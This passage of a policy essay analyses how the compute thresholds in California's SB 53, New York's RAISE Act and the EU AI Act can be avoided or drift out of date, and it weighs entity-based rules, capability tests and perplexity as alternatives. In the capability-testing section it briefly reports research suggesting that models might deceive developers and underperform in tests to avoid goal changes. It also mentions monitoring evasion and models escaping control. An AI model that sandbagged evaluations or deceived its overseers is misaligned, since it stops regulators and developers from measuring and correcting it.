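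The definition of a frontier developer is less thorough. It covers a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Including intention is useful because it brings a company under the law at the start of a large run. But the test applies to each person's own use of computing power. If two unrelated companies each do about half the training, they may produce a frontier model without either of them counting as a frontier developer.

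A developer might also try to stay under the compute threshold by dividing a training run between affiliates. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward a developer's $500 million revenue threshold, but its definitions do not add up their compute. A court might still treat two affiliates that divided a run as one developer, particularly if they had no other reason to divide it. The legislature could settle the question by applying its wording on revenue to compute as well.

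California also has no power to designate a model below 10^26. Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek's latest models, which would fall outside it even though federal testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. That is evidence of a gap in coverage but not of avoidance, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had its own reasons to use less compute.

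| Way around the threshold | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training | Counts it | Counts it |
| Distillation | Counts the teacher's writing; silent on the teacher's own training | No specific rule |
| More computation for each answer | Does not count it | Does not count it |
| Building on another company's model | One-third rule for the second company | Counts both stages for the model, but tests each developer's own compute |
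| Dividing a run between affiliates | Counts the model's cumulative total | Adds affiliates' revenue but not their compute |
| A capable model below the number | Commission can designate it | No power to designate |

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues proposed almost the same criteria.

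The department can recommend replacing compute with something else, so the review is broader than the one in SB 1047. But it is also weaker, because the department can't change anything unless the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first report. Heim and Koessler thought officials should examine a threshold at least every couple of months.

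The legislature can raise or lower the compute threshold, whereas the 1920 land law initiative let legislators tighten its rules but not relax them. A threshold that officials could only lower would soon cover the smaller developers it was meant to exempt.

### New York's lost distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by distilling one of those, if the new model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

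The cost condition was a sensible way to handle one teacher with hundreds of students. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the student in the earlier example would cost about $8.4 million, so New York's rule would have covered it. The rule would not have covered a phone-sized student with 4 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations and cost about $84,000.

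The clause applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, so it would not have covered any student of a teacher trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The act also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could have disputed whether a student's capabilities were similar enough. The act still went further on distillation than California's law.

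New York's distillation clause appears not to have survived the 2026 rewrite, because the California definitions that the state copied don't contain one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' now-shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

Uniform definitions spare developers from checking each model against several tests, but to get that uniformity New York seems to have given up a fix for a gap that lawmakers had already found. Uniform definitions also complicate later revision, because if California lowers its threshold, the other two states will have to amend their own laws or accept that a model can be a frontier model in California but not in New York.

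### Revision in practice

By December 2026, nobody appeared to have used a revision power to change a general compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the 2023 executive order "the first living example of a compute threshold". The order directed the secretary of commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but President Trump revoked it before anyone had changed the number.

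The EU's compute threshold had not changed by July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, and there is no sign of a delegated act since then. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, so it has had little experience on which to base a change. California's first review was not yet due. New York rewrote its definition, but through ordinary legislation.

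This record is too short to show that revision fails. An unchanged threshold could mean that officials still think it works, or that they are struggling to keep up. Some doubt that the power to update it would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper that favors regulating companies, warns that updating the criteria "may prove a difficult task".

The case for revision has spread beyond its first defenders. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden "relatively benign models". Heim and Koessler worried that a low threshold would do the same. By late 2026, some in the debate wanted to lower the American threshold to 10^25.

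A regularly updated federal threshold could spare the states much of the work of revising their own, but an outdated one could hold them back. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that the three state laws let developers meet some of their duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. California's yearly review must also take account of any federal definition. Agreement on a federal threshold may be hard to reach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds continuing disputes over definitions and scope.

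Two reports from late 2026 judge the state laws favorably but treat them as unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and expects the evidence that developers must now disclose to inform later policy. If so, the threshold also helps officials revise it, because the companies it covers supply much of the evidence they need. But developers below the threshold supply much less, so officials will know least about the models they may have wrongly left out.

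The American Enterprise Institute's October report focuses on what covered companies must do, and defends mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This supports light duties for companies above the threshold. But the threshold is itself a detailed rule, and AI can change fast enough to make it out of date between yearly reviews.

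## The case for regulating the company or the capability

A legislature could also stop counting operations and instead apply the law to any company that spends enough on AI research, or to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Supporters of both ideas expect them to outlast a compute threshold because neither depends on how a developer trains a model. But each still needs a cutoff, and Japanese farmers got around the 1913 act by changing whatever its cutoffs measured. Legislators should judge any replacement by what a company would have to change to fall outside it and how much that would cost.

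### Coverage by research spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the main case for an entity-based rule, which applies to a company because of the company's own features rather than those of a single model. Ball, the policy writer who expected compute thresholds to fail once a rule imposed real burdens, has since joined OpenAI. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

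Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the wording as an illustration, and a legislature could pick another sum or count only spending on compute.

Much of their case rests on o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, when many people had expected it to follow GPT-4 with a model that took far more training compute. O1-mini outdid many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would almost certainly not have covered it. A spending rule would cover a company with a research budget in the billions whichever model it decided to build.

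A spending rule also avoids some awkward questions about how to count compute. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its later use count as training? Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model is covered too. They could settle all of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

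Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duties, as well as the trigger, to apply to the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and neither danger is a property of a model. Company-wide duties would also spare lawmakers from defining a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. The company could regularly report any major new capability in anything it was training, storing or using.

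Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial firms at the company level because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It approves drugs one at a time because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Federal executive branch officials are considering another company-level design, according to an article in Lawfare. An industry body would write rules with the force of law for all frontier AI developers and enforce them itself, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

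### Revenue tests in the state laws

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already mix the two approaches by combining a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a related mixture, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, a possible "intermediate step" toward a rule based on the company alone.

A company has to meet both conditions before the heaviest duties apply, so the revenue test can only narrow the coverage that the compute threshold provides. Four invented companies show how this differs from a spending rule:

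| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual research spending | California's SB 53 | Sample $1 billion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Heaviest duties | Covered |
| Established laboratory with more efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with rich investors and no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
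| Small company improving a free model | 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The best argument for a spending rule is the laboratory with more efficient methods, which may have the most capable model of the four but falls outside California's law. The example is plausible. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

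The laboratory with no product shows why revenue is a weak measure: a company can build a powerful model long before it sells anything. California's revenue threshold spares small firms, as intended, but it also spares a firm that is small only in sales. A company would be unlikely to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework, so the exemption is mostly a gap in coverage and not an opportunity for avoidance.

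A threshold based on the number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues mention as another possible option, would leave a similar gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house and uses it to make money on the financial markets. That model would have no outside users.

### Splitting the spending

A developer could get its research spending below $1 billion by doing less research, but then it would fall behind its competitors. It would lose much less by moving some of the spending to another company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to consider setting up several companies and dividing the research costs among them so that none reaches the limit. California lawyers used farming companies in a similar way under the 1913 act.

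Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other areas of law already have ways to deal with companies that split themselves up to avoid regulation. A court can "pierce the veil", which means disregarding a company's separate legal existence and holding its owners responsible. Labor law can treat several companies as one employer if they operate as a single business, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so they think an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

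This argument is convincing for a developer that divides itself on paper. But the sample wording needs to be changed, because it refers to "an individual or entity" and does not add up the spending of affiliates. SB 53 already adds up affiliates' revenue, and a legislature could borrow its language.

Real partnerships are harder to deal with. Suppose a cloud company supplies $600 million of computing in return for shares in a startup, and the startup spends another $600 million on staff, data and experiments. The companies have different owners and good business reasons to work together. If the law treats the computing as the cloud company's expense, neither reaches $1 billion. A drafter could count computing at market value no matter who pays for it, but would then need rules for setting that value.

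Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a spending rule will miss dangerous models from smaller companies. At the price Heim and Koessler used, $1 billion would pay for 10^26 operations about fourteen times over, though salaries and experiments take up much of a research budget. As training methods improve, a company spending far less than $1 billion might build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

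They admit that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate models behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and they argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because some dangers will come from the most advanced systems. A spending rule therefore deals with only part of the problem of drift. It continues to cover large developers when their methods improve, but the same improvements help companies that it never covered.

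The $1 billion figure would also need revision from time to time. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect fewer revisions than a compute threshold would need, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Legislators can also follow a change in spending more easily than a change in training methods.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger applies the law to a model that can do a specified dangerous task. A tester might ask the model to break into a copy of a company's network, and the law would apply if the model succeeded often enough. A developer could not get around a good test by distilling the model or giving it more reinforcement learning, because the test would detect any ability the model gained.

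The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop such a definition. The federal center would consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and keep it current.

A developer could stay outside a capability trigger by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one or tell anyone about it. They consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about AI risks. A law could require tests, but it would then need another trigger, such as spending or compute, to determine which developers must run them.

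A developer could also understate a model's capabilities by testing it poorly. Training the model to fail and presenting the score as genuine would be evasion. But if the law let developers choose the test method, a developer might lawfully test a model without the tools that customers will give it, or allow only one attempt at each task. Repeated attempts can greatly improve a model's results, so a single-attempt test shows little about what an attacker could do with a thousand attempts.

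The model might even underperform without its developer's knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how well those experiments predict ordinary behavior. If a model deceived its developer this way during a test, the company would not be avoiding the rule, and an amendment aimed at companies would not help.

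Timing is another difficulty, because a developer cannot test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some dangerous properties may arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Outside testers can remove some of the developer's control over the result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that assesses AI risks, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An assessment like this can inform officials, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a law applies, because the company could dispute the interpretation and the public could not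 check it.

California is not yet ready to rely on such tests. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity, a much simpler measure than a set of capability tests. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

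Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower score. Researchers often quote the loss, also called log-perplexity, and call it pretraining loss when they measure it before reinforcement learning.

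Pachocki argues that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that this measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Perplexity also has an advantage over compute when training methods improve. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations predicts text as well as an older one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, the two have the same perplexity, but a compute threshold of 10^26 would cover only the older one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

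On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

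Altman and Brockman were proposing an agreement among laboratories, not a replacement for the threshold in SB 53. A legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers. But a limit that stops a laboratory from building a better model burdens it far more than a duty to publish a safety framework, so the laboratory would have a much stronger reason to get around the limit.

### Kaplan's reply

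Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that pretraining loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI. Faisal gives the figures:

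| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates only its rough minimum capability. A model that predicts text less well than another may be just as capable after further training.

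Pretraining scores can fail to reflect gains in capability for years. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. For most of that time, a limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains his point that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong. This would cost almost nothing. The developer might, for example, leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the model that material later. A developer that stays under a compute threshold by cutting a run short at least ends up with a weaker model.

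Regulators would also need a common test. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Anthropic used different data and units, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Scores also vary with how a developer splits text into tokens. A regulator could remove the token problem by measuring loss per character on a secret collection of text, but a developer could still make its model worse at prediction until the test was over.

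Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, practice settings where a model attempts tasks and is scored, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, companies that avoided the limit could end up with more dangerous models than they would have had without it.

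The capability scores come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. But the loss figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI, and Don't Worry About the Vase had raised the problem of reinforcement learning before Kaplan did. Kaplan's criticism most weakens the case for a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested using loss together with other measurements.

Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI notes that better software can produce the same capability with less compute. Perplexity and a capability score both take account of better software, but only the capability score also reflects reinforcement learning.

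A developer could lower its capability score by making its model worse, but customers would notice if it sold them the weakened model. If the developer used the model only internally, no customers would see it, so its ability would be easier to hide. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to do this, giving auditors access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

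Auditors and capability tests would fit within an entity-based rule. If the law requires every company with a large enough research budget to test all its powerful models, a company cannot escape the law by leaving one untested. Heim and Koessler proposed the same sequence, but with operations rather than dollars as the first filter. A company would still have an incentive to test gently if a high score brought heavier duties, so the auditors would need the power to choose the tests and run them themselves.

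## Whether models fall below the threshold by design or through progress

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, so some of the most capable models in the world are not frontier models under California law.

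Critics of compute thresholds predicted that powerful models would fall below them. Some expected developers to do this deliberately, whereas Heim and Koessler expected it to happen unintentionally as training methods improved. Kaplan's explanation is closer to theirs. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. But a company that had been avoiding the law would probably say the same, so his statement alone can't show which explanation is correct.

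The disclosed figure counts compute in roughly the same way as California does. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification that the figure includes post-training, as California's count does.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip supplies and prices, wrote in reply to backslashN that he had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks the true figure could be about a quarter of that. Part of the error may have come from his assumption that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which older chips perform about twice as fast as 16-bit. He suspects it used 16-bit. If a well-informed outsider can misjudge a model by a factor of four, the public has no reliable way to tell which side of 10^26 a model is on.

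### Duties of the company and duties for each model

Releasing a model below 10^26 does not take a company out of SB 53. Under the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer with a single frontier model and keeps that status if its later models are smaller. Kaplan wrote of "most" of the year's models, which suggests that at least one was above the threshold. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable were above it, and probably Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right about any of them, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

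The law nevertheless ties most of its duties to particular models. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The bill's official summary, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, describes assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". SB 53 requires incident reports only for incidents involving frontier models and encourages them for others. Every frontier developer must file the required reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident involves death or serious injury, according to another guide in the National Law Review.

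| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Effect on a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell employees about their whistleblower rights | Every frontier developer | The company owes this whatever models it releases |
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The company must have one, but it need not cover this model |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Every frontier developer | Not required |
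| Assess risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Voluntary |

A company like Anthropic is therefore covered, but many of its models are not. It could release a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without the report required for one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, even if the first model were more capable. A laboratory efficient enough never to cross the threshold would not be covered.

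When models fall below the threshold, the public loses information about them, not a safety test. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can also publish the same information voluntarily. Still, SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so it loses much of its purpose if it does not apply to many of the leading models.

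The gap is narrower in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 operations and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 is well above it. Kaplan's statement that many models used considerably less than 10^26 does not establish whether any used less than 10^25.

### The arithmetic of drift

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and the size of that reduction determines how long a fixed threshold keeps its coverage. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by first placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relation between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

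C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares one training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

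e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6^t after t years, or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Progress at this rate covers the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds in about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no drift, to 50, which would use up a tenfold margin in seven months. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for each family, with the average for comparison, give quite different lifetimes for a threshold:

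| Basis for k | Yearly factor | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| First Llama family | 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| Average of the three | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates, but find no strong reason to exclude it. They assume that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, although the compute required might fall faster for very large runs. Any such estimate also depends on its starting point. If a company trains a model with far more compute than necessary, the next model to match it will make progress look faster than it was.

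The estimate probably understates how fast the compute that counts under SB 53 is falling, because it excludes distilled models. It excludes them because a student model's own training compute does not reflect the work that went into its teacher. California's definition has no specific rule for adding that work, so the compute that counts could fall faster than sixfold a year where developers rely on distillation.

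Drift can occur even while the leading laboratories use more compute every year. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that with compute held fixed. By their equation, the remainder would take roughly 4.5 times more compute each year. On these figures, a laboratory following the trend should eventually train its best models well above the 10^26 threshold, while other developers reproduce last year's capabilities below it. Anthropic's disclosure is a little surprising given this trend, because some of the models below the threshold were advancing the frontier.

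Ordinary progress could also bring models below the threshold. Nesov guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods introduced since then are worth about three times the compute. If he is right, a developer using those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations. Within a generation of models, a model as capable as one that was clearly covered could therefore reach the law's threshold, and a further small improvement in methods would take it below.

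The same arithmetic makes lowering the threshold an awkward remedy. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations then would take 10^25 by about January 2027, when the first review of the law's definitions is due. It would take only about 1.8 × 10^24 by January 2028, when an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect. A threshold that low would cover training runs costing about $1.3 million at the price Heim and Koessler used.

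A legislature that tried to keep covering the same capability would soon be regulating university groups and small startups. Sometimes it should, for example when models can help build a biological weapon. But losing coverage matters less where, as Heim and Koessler noted, society has become better at withstanding attacks.

### Evidence of deliberate avoidance

There appears to be no public evidence that any AI developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to escape a rule. Researchers have only described how a company could do it, and Anthropic has shown only that capable models can fall below the American threshold.

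In Anthropic's case, the circumstances suggest that the models were not designed to fall below the threshold. A company trimming its models to fit under 10^26 operations would have reason to stay close to that limit, since cutting compute further would make them less capable. Kaplan describes many models that used considerably less. Models between the two thresholds also existed before SB 53. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a writer's note that Anthropic had told them Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. It had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which would buy roughly 3 to 6 × 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's price.

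No American threshold of 10^26 was in force at that point. Anthropic also told the writer that its future models would be much bigger. A company planning to stay under 10^26 is unlikely to have said that, though a new law can change a company's plans.

The legal benefit would have been small as well, since a company that the law already covers avoids only a transparency report and some risk assessments. The harm from permanently limiting compute would be much larger. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, a laboratory that never used more compute would gain 0.3 units of capability a year while the frontier gained 0.55, so it would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. Their range for progress at fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units, gives a yearly loss of between one and ten months.

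That calculation applies to a company competing to build the best model. A company that never expected to lead would give up less by stopping at 9 × 10^25, and it would stay outside the law completely. A laboratory training a second, cheaper model might give up nothing, because it wanted a smaller model anyway. If the law slightly influenced such a decision, nobody outside the company would know.

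The lack of evidence of deliberate avoidance is therefore only weak reassurance. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and most developers do not publish their training compute, so nobody can check whether an unusual number of models fall just below 10^26 operations. Avoidance of the land law is much better documented, in testimony like Hayao Yano's and in deeds, contracts and guardians' accounts. Companies do not have to file comparable records for models below the compute threshold.

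Duties have also been light so far, but that may change. On November 18, 2026, the California Governor's office recommended standards set by the state, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Such powers would give developers more reason to stay outside the law. The recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, which would partly guard against this. If legislators do apply those standards to every company, a developer would gain little by keeping its models under a compute threshold. The threshold will matter more than it has before if they instead attach the heavier duties to the existing definition of a frontier model.

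### The proposed threshold of 10^25

A proposal to lower the American threshold was already circulating when Kaplan published his figures. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models as frontier systems if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Europe uses.

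Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had been promoting the ideas in the draft bill for months. Lawmakers wanted to see how the ideas would look as a bill, and the draft went to a small number of congressional offices. Cimino also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wants in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

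David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objected to the bill the day after the leak in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. EconoTimes reports that on November 30 he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

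Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, 10^27 is a poor estimate of the compute Anthropic needs to build a frontier model. Sacks may be right about the largest runs at other companies, but if Nesov's guesses are correct, a threshold near Sacks's figure would miss every model Anthropic had released. Nesov expects the first Anthropic model above it to be the one whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, at about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Sacks measures the frontier by the compute of the biggest models, but the threshold is meant to find the most dangerous ones.

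Sacks's concern about smaller companies is stronger. If computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs closer to $3 million than the $7 million they give, and a well-funded startup can afford that. Sacks worries that a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time, while people who want a lower threshold worry that capabilities it once covered will fall below it.

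"Most of Silicon Valley" is nevertheless an exaggeration if the rule applies only to companies that train large models from scratch. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found 12 developers with models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and most startups use a model someone else trained. The prediction would be more plausible if a startup that fine-tuned a large free model had to count the compute used to train the original. A legislature can avoid that result without raising the threshold by counting only substantial modifications, as Europe does, or by adding a revenue test like California's.

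Safety advocates attacked the draft from the opposite direction, mainly over what the government could do once a model was covered. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the laboratories and their models, but the laboratories could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results.

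Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought Cimino's reply offered to adjust details without admitting the central problem. On October 20, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

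Sacks and Hashim both suspected that the draft served Anthropic's business interests, and they may be right. But the draft is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape regulation by keeping models small. Anthropic presumably knew how much compute its models had used, and it proposed a compute threshold that would bring many of them, which the state laws had not covered, under a federal law.

Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would restore coverage that better training methods have taken away, but at a sixfold yearly gain it would make up for only about 15 months of progress. California addressed a different problem in 1923, when it banned cropping contracts. Nobody has identified a similar arrangement that the lower threshold would forbid.

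Congress could take that long to pass the bill. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft would also override some state AI laws. If those included the states' frontier model laws, and Congress wrote a 10^25 threshold into the statute without giving anyone power to change it, correcting the threshold again would take another act of Congress.

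## How firms responded to earlier numerical cutoffs

Compute thresholds are too new, and developers' figures too private, to show how much companies redesign to stay under a cutoff. Two older sets of rules provide better evidence. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China with numerical limits on each chip's performance. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, has built three products to fit under the limits. In France, many labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and economists have debated why so many firms report 49.

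### The 2022 chip limits

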